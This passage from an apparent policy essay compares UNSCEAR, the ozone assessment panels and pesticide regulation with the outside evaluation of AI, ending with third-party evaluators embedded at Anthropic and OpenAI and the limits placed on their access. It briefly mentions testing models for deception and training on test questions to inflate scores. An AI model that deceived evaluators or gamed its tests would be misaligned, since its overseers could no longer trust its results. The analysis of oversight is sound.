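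The treaty's terms are just as ambiguous. They spared underground tests, as one would expect if governments cared about fallout, but also if they could agree only on a ban they could police, since underground tests were the hardest to detect. Higuchi gives weight to fallout, but credits activists, the development of underground testing and local surveys as well as the committee. In places such as Minnesota and Wales, residents and scientists checked their own food and found unusually contaminated milk and wheat, which forced officials to admit how little evidence they had for their assurances. UNSCEAR probably made the danger harder for governments to deny, but nobody can show that the treaty would have failed without it.

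### Chernobyl and Fukushima

Fallout had divided the governments on the committee, so each side had a reason to catch the other's errors. They may have had less reason to do so with nuclear accidents, because many of them run or support nuclear power stations and might all prefer a reassuring answer.

In its 2008 report, UNSCEAR found that 134 plant staff and emergency workers had suffered acute radiation sickness after the 1986 explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and that 28 of them died within months. By 2005, doctors had diagnosed more than 6,000 thyroid cancers among people who were under 18 and living in the affected areas at the time of the accident, and 15 of these cancers had been fatal. The committee attributed a substantial share of the cancers to milk containing radioactive iodine, but found no persuasive evidence of any other radiation effect in the general population.

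UNSCEAR declined to estimate how many people might eventually fall ill from low doses after Chernobyl, because it considered the uncertainty unacceptable. Half a century earlier, it had published such estimates for fallout, with enormous ranges. The Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN bodies and governments that included UNSCEAR, had projected up to about 4,000 deaths among the most exposed people. UNSCEAR's mandate to report effects allows either choice, since it does not specify whether "effects" include harm that scientists can calculate but could never distinguish from the ordinary cancer rate. Counting that harm makes an accident look much more serious.

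The same issue arose after the 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. In its 2013 report, UNSCEAR estimated that adults in the evacuated areas received an average of less than 10 millisieverts in the first year. The millisievert measures radiation dose by the harm it may do, and people receive two or three a year from natural sources. The roughly 25,000 workers at the plant received an average of about 12 millisieverts over 19 months. The committee expected no "discernible" rise in cancer among the public.

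Critics had objected before the full report appeared. *U.N. Downplays Health Effects of Nuclear Radiation* (2013), an article from the news agency IPS, describes doctors and campaigners who considered the UN's statements on the accident inaccurate. Others, including national branches of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, complained that the estimates of workers' doses relied on records from the plant's operator.

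Some critics also think the committee is too close to the nuclear establishment, and some people have held roles in both. Shields Warren, the first American representative, had directed the biology and medicine division of the Atomic Energy Commission. *Clarifying the Paradigm on Radiation Effects & Safety Management* (González, 2014) lists González as both a representative at UNSCEAR and a member of the Commission on Safety Standards, which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency promotes nuclear power as well as setting safety standards. *Demystifying radiation*, which González published in the World Nuclear Association's news service, presents UNSCEAR's findings as a corrective to views held "among the misinformed". These ties do not show that the findings are wrong, but they explain why someone who distrusts the industry would not regard the committee as independent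 of it.

The committee has mainly answered the scientific objections. It explained that "no discernible increase" meant that disease statistics would probably not reveal an effect, and did not rule out individual cases. It recalculated a sample of the workers' doses and broadly agreed with the operator, but acknowledged that monitoring had begun too late to detect some short-lived substances. It then reviewed newer studies several times and, in a 2021 report, found no harm to residents' health that it could directly attribute to radiation. It thought that sensitive ultrasound screening, rather than radiation, explained the many thyroid cancers found in local children. These answers are serious, but they do not resolve the complaint about appointments, because governments still choose the scientists who carry out the reviews.

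### What outsiders can measure

UNSCEAR could survive the Cold War with state-appointed members because fallout crossed borders. A laboratory in Tokyo or Stockholm could measure strontium in rice or rain without anyone's permission. In 1958 Sweden told the General Assembly that it had observed radioactivity in the upper atmosphere at five times the previous maximum. In 1973 Australia complained to the International Court of Justice, in its *Request for the indication of Interim Measures of Protection*, that French fallout was landing on its territory. In 1986 instruments at a Swedish power station detected contamination from Chernobyl before the Soviet government announced the accident.

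Outsiders could measure fallout levels better than they could measure health effects. To estimate cancer risk, scientists relied heavily on studies of Hiroshima and Nagasaki survivors run by an American-funded commission. Higuchi points out that the 1963 treaty also hid the arms race's harm to health and the environment from public view by driving tests underground.

Outsiders can study some parts of AI as readily as they could study fallout. Anyone can put questions to a model that its developer offers to the public. If the developer also releases the weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned, scientists in a rival country can run and test it on their own machines without permission. Satellites can photograph large data centres, whose size and power supply indicate roughly how much computing they can do.

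A model that a company or an army uses only internally is more like an underground test. Observers can see from a busy data centre that someone is training or running something, but not what it can do. The model's effects may reach other countries, for instance through a cyberattack, but the victim often won't be able to tell which model was involved, or whether one was. Fallout was more informative, since chemists could often work out from the debris what kind of bomb had exploded. A panel of state-appointed experts could therefore check rival governments' claims about released models much as UNSCEAR checked claims about fallout, but for unreleased models it would have to trust the owner or negotiate access.

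A neutral mandate is easier to copy, and the UN AI panel already has one, but it treats military activity differently from UNSCEAR's. In 1955 Britain kept weapons policy out of UNSCEAR's remit but insisted that the committee treat military and peaceful sources of radiation alike, because both affect the body in the same way. The committee could therefore assess the by-products of a weapons programme without discussing the weapons. The AI panel's non-military remit excludes military AI itself as well as policy on it. The panel can examine a general-purpose model that armies also use, but it has no clear authority to report on military AI's effects on civilians, the nearest equivalent to fallout.

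## Surprise: the Antarctic ozone hole and the Ozone Trends Panel

The loss of ozone over Antarctica was harder to foresee than fallout, which people knew to look for because they knew bombs had exploded. In 1982 the US National Academy of Sciences suggested that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, might destroy 5 to 9% of the world's ozone over a century. Three years later Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels over Antarctica had already fallen by about 30%.

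A scientific surprise of this kind is an observation outside the range that assessments had given, whereas ordinary uncertainty is the spread within that range. UNSCEAR's estimate of 2,000 to 30,000 leukaemia cases a year was very uncertain, but a cautious government could plan for the higher figure. Planning for a 9% loss of ozone would not have prepared a government for the much larger loss observed over the Antarctic.

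The 9% and 30% figures are not directly comparable because the academy estimated a global average, while the British team reported on one region in one month. But Douglass, Newman and Solomon (2014) note in *The Antarctic ozone hole* that the loss was unexpected in its date, place and season as well as its size, and that no study had predicted that chlorine would affect the Antarctic lower stratosphere.

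### Why no model predicted it

Ozone in the stratosphere, roughly 10 to 50 kilometres up, absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise damage DNA. In the early 1970s Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland identified CFCs as a growing source of chlorine there. Chlorine is a catalyst, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules.

Scientists expected ozone loss to appear first at about 40 kilometres. There is little ozone at that height, so they thought total ozone would fall by only about 1% per decade, too little to detect for ten years or more. They believed that most of the chlorine lower down was in two compounds that do not react with ozone. The only important destructive cycle they knew of also needed free oxygen atoms, which are scarce in the Antarctic lower stratosphere because little ultraviolet light gets there when the Sun is low.

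Douglass and colleagues explain that the models lacked chemistry that begins on thin clouds over Antarctica in winter. A ring of strong winds isolates the air there, which cools below −80 °C, and the clouds form. On the cloud particles, the two harmless compounds react and release chlorine gas. When the Sun returns in spring, even weak visible light splits this gas into chlorine atoms, and each atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone to form chlorine monoxide. Pairs of chlorine monoxide molecules then combine, and weak light breaks them up, freeing the chlorine to react with ozone again. This cycle needs no free oxygen atoms. From late August it destroys 1 to 2% of the ozone a day, and by early October almost none remains between 16 and 20 kilometres.

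Antarctic expeditions had reported such clouds since about 1900, but nobody had understood their role in the chemistry. The academy's range could reflect only uncertainty about known reactions.

### Did NASA's software throw the data away?

The American satellite Nimbus-7 had measured ozone over the whole planet since 1978, so people asked why NASA had not found the hole first. The popular answer is that NASA's software discarded the low readings as errors and its scientists noticed only after the British paper appeared. In *What did NASA know?*, Gavin (2017) admits to often repeating this story before checking it.

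The software flagged the readings it rejected but kept them. It calculated ozone by comparing measurements with 21 standard profiles, the lowest of which contained 200 Dobson units. (A hundred Dobson units would make a layer one millimetre thick at ground-level pressure.) Readings far below 200 were unreliable, so the software flagged anything under 180.

*The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018) reports that NASA was about nine months behind in processing its data and did not reach the October 1983 readings until June 1984. The team noticed the flags within hours. It ruled out a fault in the satellite and looked for a ground measurement to compare with the satellite data. The trusted station at the South Pole had recorded normal ozone, about twice the satellite's figure. The station's measurements were wrong because its staff had read the wrong channels on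 the instrument, but it did not retract them until 1986. The British readings from Halley Bay, which would have settled the matter, were not in the public archive.

The South Pole readings for October 1984 finally matched the satellite data. In December the NASA team submitted an abstract to a conference in Prague, which took place the following August, three months after the British paper was published.

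The two groups had nearly made contact in October 1983, when Shanklin wrote to a NASA centre to ask whether satellites could confirm the low values at Halley Bay. The centre did not handle satellite data, and there is no record that anyone forwarded the letter to the people who did. The Japanese scientist Shigeru Chubachi also reported low readings at a conference in 1984, but few people paid attention.

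Bhartia and McPeters are defending their own team, and Farman remembered events differently. In an interview that a reader quotes beneath Gavin's article, he said NASA's software had flagged most of the October data and nobody was looking. The December abstract shows that the team knew of the low values before the British paper came out, but not how quickly it had noticed them. Gavin blames poor communication between groups more than overconfidence in software, and thinks someone else would soon have found the hole if Farman had not.

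### Finding the cause

Late in 1985, three explanations for the ozone hole were still credible. Farman's team blamed chlorine from CFCs. Others thought winds were lifting ozone-poor air from below, or that the loss followed the Sun's roughly 11-year cycle of activity.

Scientists took balloons, aircraft and better ground instruments to Antarctica to find out what was causing the ozone hole. In 1986 Susan Solomon and colleagues proposed an explanation involving chemical reactions on cloud particles. In 1987 a NASA-led expedition flew instruments into the region and found what Gavin calls definitive evidence for chlorine's role.

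The expeditions could not show whether ozone was also thinning over the rest of the world. Satellite data appeared to show a global loss of about 1% a year since 1979, while ground stations showed a smaller loss. If the satellite data were accurate, the loss was far greater than any model had predicted.

### How the panel reconciled the instruments

In October 1986 NASA and two other American agencies set up the Ozone Trends Panel with the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme. Robert Watson of NASA chaired it, and more than 100 scientists took part. The panel reanalysed nearly all the ground and satellite measurements, whereas most assessments review published papers.

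The two main ozone instruments on Nimbus-7 shared a diffuser plate, a surface that scatters sunlight into them as a reference. The plate had deteriorated in space, and the satellite data alone could not show how fast. Earlier analysts had assumed the wrong rate, so part of the apparent ozone loss was due to the plate's deterioration.

The ground stations used Dobson spectrophotometers, which measure the ozone overhead from the ultraviolet light that gets through. The stations covered much less of the world than the satellite, but staff could recalibrate their instruments. The panel compared satellite and ground readings taken at almost the same time near northern stations, and adjusted the satellite record to match the ground readings. It could then use the satellite's wide coverage without relying on the plate.

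The corrected record showed a fall of 2 to 3% between October 1978 and October 1985, compared with about 7% for a loss of 1% a year. Even this smaller fall was partly natural. The Sun became less active over the same years, which alone should have reduced ozone by 0.7 to 2%.

The ground record was longer, so the panel could allow for the solar cycle and a regular shift in tropical winds. The panel announced its findings in March 1988. The most important finding concerned latitudes between 30 and 64 degrees north, which include most of Europe and the United States.

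| Where and when | What the panel found |
|---|---|
| Northern latitudes, whole year, 1969–1986 | Loss of 1.7 to 3.0% |
| Northern latitudes, December to March, 1969–1986 | Loss of 2.3 to 6.2%; models had predicted 0.8 to 2.0% for winter |
| Antarctica in spring, over about a decade | Loss of more than 50% overall, and 95% at some heights between 15 and 20 km |

The panel was more confident about some of these losses than others. It concluded that the "weight of evidence strongly indicates" that man-made chlorine was the main cause of the Antarctic loss. For the northern losses it said only that CFCs and other gases might be wholly or partly responsible. It also found that ground data for the tropics and most of the southern hemisphere were too poor to show any trend.

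The panel rejected the most alarming claim about global ozone but confirmed a smaller loss that was still larger than the models had predicted. That made it hard to accuse the panel of just looking for bad news.

### What the assessment changed

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, six months before the panel reported, so the panel cannot take credit for it. Scientists were still debating the cause of the hole at the time. Governments had already signed a framework treaty, the Vienna Convention, in March 1985, two months before the British paper. Bhartia and McPeters think the discovery of the hole arguably had no direct influence on the signing of the protocol, though it helped the public and politicians accept the cuts. Douglass and colleagues call it a "vivid backdrop to the negotiations".

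The case that the panel influenced what came next is stronger. Days after the panel announced its findings, DuPont, an American chemical company and the world's largest producer of CFCs, said it would stop making them. The treaty gave DuPont one reason to stop, because it meant the market would shrink, and DuPont could also hope to profit from selling substitutes. But the treaty at first only limited production, so DuPont was going further than it required.

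Both reasons had existed for months, so they explain DuPont's willingness to stop better than its decision to do so that March. The 1987 expedition had also removed much of the doubt about Antarctica. The panel added evidence of losses over the countries where many of DuPont's customers lived. That evidence probably affected the timing of the decision, but DuPont might well have stopped within a few years anyway.

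Governments later strengthened the protocol until it ended CFC production. Douglass and colleagues describe a simulation in which emissions instead kept growing by 3% a year and severe ozone loss covered the globe by 2060.

### The return of CFC-11

In 2018 scientists detected an unexpected rise in emissions of CFC-11, which countries should by then have phased out completely. The chemistry was no longer in doubt, but scientists were surprised by what people were doing. CFC-11 lasts about 52 years in the atmosphere and should disappear at a predictable rate, so a slower decline indicates new emissions, and scientists could use atmospheric measurements to check countries' own reports.

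It was harder to tell who was responsible. *Expanding the Watch* (Dulguerov, Kaveri and Moreno Valero, 2026) says the emissions may have come from several regions, particularly East Asia. The treaty's Scientific Assessment Panel concluded that there were too few regional stations to trace such emissions to their source. The member governments asked for a study of the gaps in 2021, for possible station sites and costs in 2023, and later for a small number of pilot projects. Seven years after the discovery, they were still arranging funding for the pilots.

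The same method has since revealed a larger discrepancy. HFC-23 is a powerful greenhouse gas, mostly a by-product of making a refrigerant. Known sources should have emitted at most 3,700 tonnes of it in 2023, but measurements of the air imply about 14,200 tonnes, and nobody can yet explain the difference. Some emissions are legal, such as those from ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw materials. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) argues that these emissions are slowing the recovery.

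### The assessment cycle and its measurements today

The Scientific Assessment Panel has made ozone assessment routine, reporting every four years. The protocol's other two standing panels cover technology and environmental effects. According to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), the panel's latest report has four co-chairs, from Britain, Rwanda and the United States, and draws on hundreds of experts. It also covers a proposal to cool the planet by injecting particles into the stratosphere, which the founders did not have to consider.

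The panel circulated a discussion paper in 2024 and recruited authors in early 2025. According to the timetable from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), outside experts reviewed one draft in autumn 2025 and another in April 2026. The authors could cite only papers that journals had accepted by 1 June. In July they met in Geneva to review the executive summary, which was due in September, three months before the full report.

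This would be too slow in an emergency, but ozone recovers over decades. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that the 2022 assessment projected a return to 1980 ozone levels by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

A few years of measurements would not be enough to check that forecast. The 2025 hole was among the smallest in decades (WMO, 2026) and the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, so anyone with only those two years of data might conclude that the treaty had failed. But NOAA (2026) attributes the 2026 hole's size to unusual weather and estimates that it would have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-destroying chemicals had been at their 2000 peak.

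Dulguerov and colleagues count 55 countries running the network that provides the long record, with more than 50 Dobson instruments and 85 of a newer type, the Brewer. Dobsons need calibration every five years and Brewers every two, because errors of a few per cent could hide the trend. Many of the instruments are ageing, and Japan has closed a centre that supported stations across Asia and the south-west Pacific. WMO has warned that the number of ground stations is falling, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). Much of the calibration work depends on voluntary contributions, which are easy to cut when the news about ozone is good.

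### What could play this part for AI

The Halley Bay record revealed the hole because staff there had measured the same quantity in the same place for nearly three decades. They could do this without a theory of polar clouds or permission from a CFC manufacturer. The first condition for detecting a surprise is therefore a long series of independent measurements, and the South Pole station's mistake shows that more than one series is needed.

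The nearest equivalent for AI may be an estimate, cited by the UN AI panel, of the longest software tasks that leading systems can complete. It tracks one quantity from model to model, as the Dobson record does from year to year. But it covers only a few years and one kind of work, and critics dispute its independence.

Any AI test also has an upper limit on what it can measure, much as NASA's standard ozone profiles had a lower limit of 200 Dobson units. Once a model answers every question correctly, later models cannot score higher, even if they are more capable. Testers then need harder questions, and they have to give the old and new tests to the same models to connect the two records, which they cannot do if the developer has withdrawn the older models. Measuring ozone does not change its level, but developers may train a model on the test questions, by accident or on purpose, which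 raises its score without making it more capable in general.

A more basic difficulty is that AI has no equivalent of total ozone. A Dobson instrument detects ozone loss whatever the cause, but a test of programming skill will not reveal an unexpected ability to deceive. Records of AI systems in use, such as reports of accidents and cyberattacks, could reveal abilities that nobody thought to test for, but only after the systems are released.

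The Ozone Trends Panel's method is also hard to copy because it depended on access to the original measurements. Public agencies owned the satellites and most of the ground stations, so the panel could find the fault in the diffuser plate. If a developer's test results for a model differ from an outsider's, the UN AI panel can report the difference but cannot demand the raw results to find out why. A government institute with access to unreleased models could build a record of original measurements by running the same tests on each new model and storing the results. The institute would need steady funding for many years, which even the ozone network does not have.

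## Company-held evidence: ozone technology experts and pesticide studies

Companies held most of the knowledge about how to do without CFCs, although public agencies owned most of the instruments that revealed the loss of ozone. For example, government scientists had to ask refrigerator makers whether a new coolant damaged compressors, which the makers could find out themselves. Assessment bodies have obtained such evidence by giving company experts seats, as the ozone treaty's technology panel does, or by making companies hand over their studies, as pesticide regulators do.

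### Rivals on the same committee

Mostafa Tolba, the head of the UN Environment Programme, organised the ozone treaty's panels in 1988 and wanted industry and military experts on the technology panel. Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018), in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*, report that he focused on people from organisations that had pledged to give up the chemicals and were looking for ways to do it. The technology panel soon merged with the economics panel to form the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP).

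More than 100 experts do most of TEAP's work in five committees. The committees cover refrigeration and air conditioning, foams, fire suppression, medical and chemical uses, and methyl bromide, a gas that farmers use to fumigate soil. People from industry have usually been the largest group on the committees, and a majority on some.

This weakness was less serious because the industry members often wanted different answers. A company that sold a substitute wanted governments to believe it worked. The factories that would have to buy it wanted to know its faults, and makers of competing substitutes readily pointed them out. A firm that claimed nothing could replace CFCs also risked being contradicted by one that had already replaced them. After the United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, European aerosol companies went on denying that alternatives were available, although the European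 products on sale in America no longer contained CFCs. An expert from a firm that had made the switch could have refuted them at once. Military experts were also useful, because only the armed forces could change military specifications that required ozone-depleting chemicals.

TEAP's members serve as individuals and may not take instructions from their employers. Every year they must disclose any business or financial interest in the chemicals or their substitutes, and the panel publishes the declarations. Readers can therefore see how a member might be biased, but this helps little if everyone who knows the subject has the same bias.

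The panel's early forecasts were too cautious. In 1989 it judged that countries could cut CFCs by at least 95% by 2000, but industrialised countries ended nearly all production by 1996. Forecasters also struggled to predict what would replace CFCs. In 1987 a team of experts from five countries estimated that substitute fluorocarbons would cost three to five times as much. But by 2017, according to Andersen and colleagues, only about 15% of the old uses had switched to such substitutes. For the rest, users had found other technologies, contained the gases better or given up the product. Andersen co-chaired TEAP for more than two decades, so he is not a neutral judge of it, but the dates support the claim that it helped governments speed up the phase-out. TEAP reported every year, so governments could replace a cautious forecast before it did much harm.

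The method worked less well for methyl bromide. Many growers depended on it, and few had a commercial reason to prove they could manage without it. Industrialised countries were supposed to stop using it by 2005. But governments kept granting exemptions on the advice of TEAP's committee, and American strawberry growers received them until 2016.

### The 0.5% assumption

Rivalry between firms also did not expose how much gas was leaking from chemical factories. The treaty does not limit the use of ozone-depleting chemicals as feedstocks, the raw materials for products such as refrigerants and plastics, because in principle making those products consumes them. Reimann and colleagues explain that the exemption was based on the assumptions that only 0.5% of the amount produced would escape and that feedstock production would decline.

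Production has risen instead, and typical emissions are now estimated at 3.6%, about seven times the assumed rate. Reimann and colleagues project that if factories keep losing this much, the mid-latitude ozone layer will recover about seven years later than it otherwise would, with a range of six to eleven years.

The 0.5% seems to have been a borrowed default. TEAP's chemicals committee had little data from the factories, so it used a figure from the IPCC's 2006 guidelines for national greenhouse gas inventories. The guidelines give 0.5% as the share that escapes during production of certain fluorinated gases, for countries without their own measurements. Shipping a feedstock and converting it into another chemical is a different process. The treaty has exempted feedstocks since 1990, before those guidelines existed, so governments must originally have had another reason for the exemption,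 probably a general belief that little escaped.

Committee members from chemical companies were best placed to correct the figure, but their firms had nothing to gain from doing so. Their customers didn't either, because plastic buyers have no commercial interest in how much gas escaped during production. This does not show that anyone hid data, and many plants may never have measured how much gas they lost. Scientists could discover the problem without the companies' help only because the gases ended up in the open air.

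### Studies that the applicant pays for

A company that wants to sell a pesticide must convince regulators that the product is safe enough, and the company pays for the tests. The usual justification is that taxpayers should not fund the development of a private product. The company also chooses the laboratory and owns the results, many of which are not published in journals. This arrangement gives laboratories a reason to please their clients.

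In the 1970s, American inspectors discovered that Industrial Bio-Test, one of the country's largest testing laboratories, had fabricated results. A court later convicted three of its former managers. Companies had to repeat many of the laboratory's studies, including some on the weedkiller glyphosate.

The United States responded with rules called Good Laboratory Practice (GLP), and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted an international version in 1981. Under GLP, every study has a written plan and a named director, a separate unit in the laboratory checks the work, and the laboratory keeps the raw data for government inspectors. The OECD also publishes guidelines for individual tests. Under these guidelines, a cancer study in rats or mice should have at least 50 animals of each sex at each of three doses, plus an untreated group. OECD countries accept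 one another's studies if the laboratory followed both GLP and the test guidelines.

Many countries also rely on the Joint Meeting on Pesticide Residues (JMPR), which the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the WHO have run since 1963. Its experts estimate how much of a pesticide people can safely eat. They read companies' unpublished studies in confidence, along with published research, and then publish their own evaluation.

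| Safeguard | What it helps to prevent | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| OECD test guidelines | Tests that are too small or too unusual to compare | The standard tests miss a kind of harm, or harm from the mixture on sale rather than its main ingredient |
| Good Laboratory Practice | Invented results and missing records | Someone asks the wrong question or misinterprets accurate data |
| Regulators and JMPR read the full studies | Company summaries that leave out awkward results | The company never submits a study, or outside scientists cannot point out a mistake |

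Companies sometimes leave studies out of their submissions to regulators. The Swedish researchers Axel Mie and Christina Rudén reported in 2023 that companies had submitted 35 studies of pesticides' effects on the developing brain to US regulators, but that European regulators had not received nine of them.

### Why the experts disagreed about glyphosate

The American company Monsanto began selling glyphosate in 1974 under the name Roundup. Glyphosate became the world's most widely used weedkiller after the company introduced crops that could survive it.

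In March 2015, 17 experts at a meeting of IARC, the WHO's cancer agency, classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". The classification concerns whether glyphosate can cause cancer, not how often it does. The experts found limited evidence that it causes cancer in people, mainly from studies of non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the white blood cells. They found sufficient evidence that it causes cancer in animals and strong evidence that it can damage DNA.

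That November the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a cancer hazard. In 2016 JMPR concluded that people were unlikely to get cancer from glyphosate residues in their food. The European Chemicals Agency, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and regulators in Canada, Australia and Japan also found that the evidence did not justify calling it a carcinogen.

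IARC and the regulators read different sets of evidence. IARC uses only publicly available studies. It knew of many of the companies' animal studies through a review article co-written by a Monsanto employee, but its experts said the article lacked the detail they needed to evaluate the studies. Regulators had the full reports, with results for individual animals.

Charles Benbrook, an agricultural economist who has testified for people suing Monsanto, compared the studies of DNA damage that IARC and the EPA used. IARC relied mostly on journal articles, about 70% of which reported damage. The EPA relied mostly on unpublished studies commissioned by companies, almost none of which reported damage. Benbrook also found that the EPA focused on pure glyphosate and the general public's exposure, while IARC gave more weight to commercial mixtures and workers' exposure.

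The contrast does not show which body was right. A company may prefer tests likely to give reassuring results, but journals prefer to publish positive results, and a mixture can damage DNA because of its other ingredients.

Later research on people did not settle the matter. In 2018 a publicly funded study of more than 54,000 American pesticide users found no clear link between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma. A 2019 analysis combined its data with data from older studies and estimated that the most heavily exposed people had a 41% higher risk of the disease.

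### The ghostwritten review

In 2017, lawyers for people suing Monsanto released some of the company's internal emails. In one from February 2015, Monsanto toxicologist William Heydens suggested that company staff write parts of a new paper and that outside scientists "just edit & sign their names". He added that this was how Monsanto had handled a 2000 review of glyphosate's safety by Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro. The review found that Roundup posed no health risk to people and became one of the most cited papers on the subject. Monsanto denied ghostwriting it and pointed out that the paper thanked company staff for their help.

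The journal retracted the review in late 2025, eight years after the emails came out. The journal's editor wrote that the review's conclusions about cancer were based entirely on unpublished Monsanto studies, although other studies existed, and that company employees appeared to have helped write it without credit. Good Laboratory Practice could not have prevented this, because it governs laboratory work, not the articles that summarise it.

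Regulators had a good answer to the charge that the review had misled them. EFSA said in 2017 that its experts had read the original studies rather than relying on summaries. The review's retraction did not invalidate those studies. Regulators also point out that many academic experiments on glyphosate used few animals or injected large doses, which are a poor guide to the effects of residues in food, and that journal articles seldom contain enough data to redo the statistics. The unpublished files are better in these respects. The emails are strong evidence that Monsanto interfered with the scientific literature, but they are not evidence that glyphosate causes cancer.

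The regulators' defence is weaker on independence. They read largely the same company files, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. A German agency wrote the first draft of the EU's 2015 assessment. In 2019 a study for members of the European Parliament found that the agency had copied about half the text of the chapters on published health research from the companies' application. The agency replied that it was normal to reuse a description it agreed with, but readers could not tell which judgements were the agency's own.

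### Opening the files

More than a million Europeans signed a petition asking the EU to ban glyphosate and to approve pesticides only on the basis of studies commissioned by public authorities. The EU did neither. In 2019 it passed a regulation to limit the secrecy of the studies, but the regulation covers only applications made since March 2021. The application that led the EU to renew glyphosate's approval for ten years in 2023 was made before then.

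Companies and laboratories must now notify EFSA of a study before it begins, so that it can notice if the results never arrive. EFSA publishes the studies early in its review, except for details whose release would seriously harm a company's commercial interests. Outside scientists can then comment before EFSA reaches a conclusion. In exceptional cases, the European Commission can pay for a new study to check a disputed result. Companies still choose and pay the laboratories for nearly all other studies.

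Scientists who distrust the companies' files can also buy glyphosate and test it without Monsanto's permission. Italy's Ramazzini Institute did so and reported in 2025 that rats developed more tumours, even at a daily dose that EU regulators consider acceptable. Other scientists questioned the institute's statistics.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

Outsiders cannot buy an AI model that its developer uses only internally, so they need the developer to give them access. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI. Anthropic says it cannot publish all its safety information because some of it would help criminals or is commercially sensitive, so it lets evaluators examine the information and publish their conclusions.

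According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six evaluators work in Anthropic's offices with much the same tools as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in certain predefined categories, and it decides what falls into them. A Japanese news report, 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), adds that Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and usually the design of its models. Anthropic worries that evaluators who also work with other developers might accidentally leak the design.

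Anthropic had kept more control over earlier reviews. It could have blocked publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it removed nothing from it.

A more revealing case came in November, when METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose the redactions and to tell readers whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this report. The terms it announced in October give it a narrower right to redact, so they may work better.

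The access still produced information that outsiders could not have obtained themselves. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's public report in August said AI was speeding up the company's research, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version said a factor above two was plausible. Most of the METR team concluded that by October the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, although 1.3 or three times would not have surprised them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed its early-warning threshold.

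Outsiders cannot check these estimates properly. Brinsa quotes METR's own view that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Liam Byrne, chair of a British House of Commons committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report, and the company declined. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) replied on 4 December that commercial secrecy was a reason not to publish the material but did not rule out showing it to Parliament in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December.

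OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside groups: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, will spend six weeks reviewing how OpenAI tests its models for problems such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce takes no payment and will report which requests OpenAI refused. It will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may not publish any results about it. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete findings.

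Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may not remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. But Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the limits on access may prevent Apollo from reaching a definite answer. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of another safety research group, complains that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

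### What it would take to copy the older methods

The evaluators are in much the same position as a regulator reading an unpublished pesticide study, but a regulator can refuse to approve the product if the company withholds something. Anthropic could decline METR's requests, and OpenAI can decline Transluce's, with little consequence beyond embarrassment. The evaluators' right to say publicly what the companies refused them is one of the most valuable terms they have negotiated, though it works only while the companies care about their reputations.

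Evaluators' funding is another weak point. Anthropic says evaluators should not depend financially on the company they assess and, according to 春夏冬, would prefer governments or a pooled fund to pay them. Neither source exists yet, so Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluations. It is also in talks with METR and other nonprofit evaluators about a trial in which they would fund some of the work themselves.

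AI evaluators also lack agreed tests. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, told a conference that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare. Guidelines like the OECD's would help, but a test of AI may become too easy within a year, while a standard cancer study in rats can stay useful for decades.

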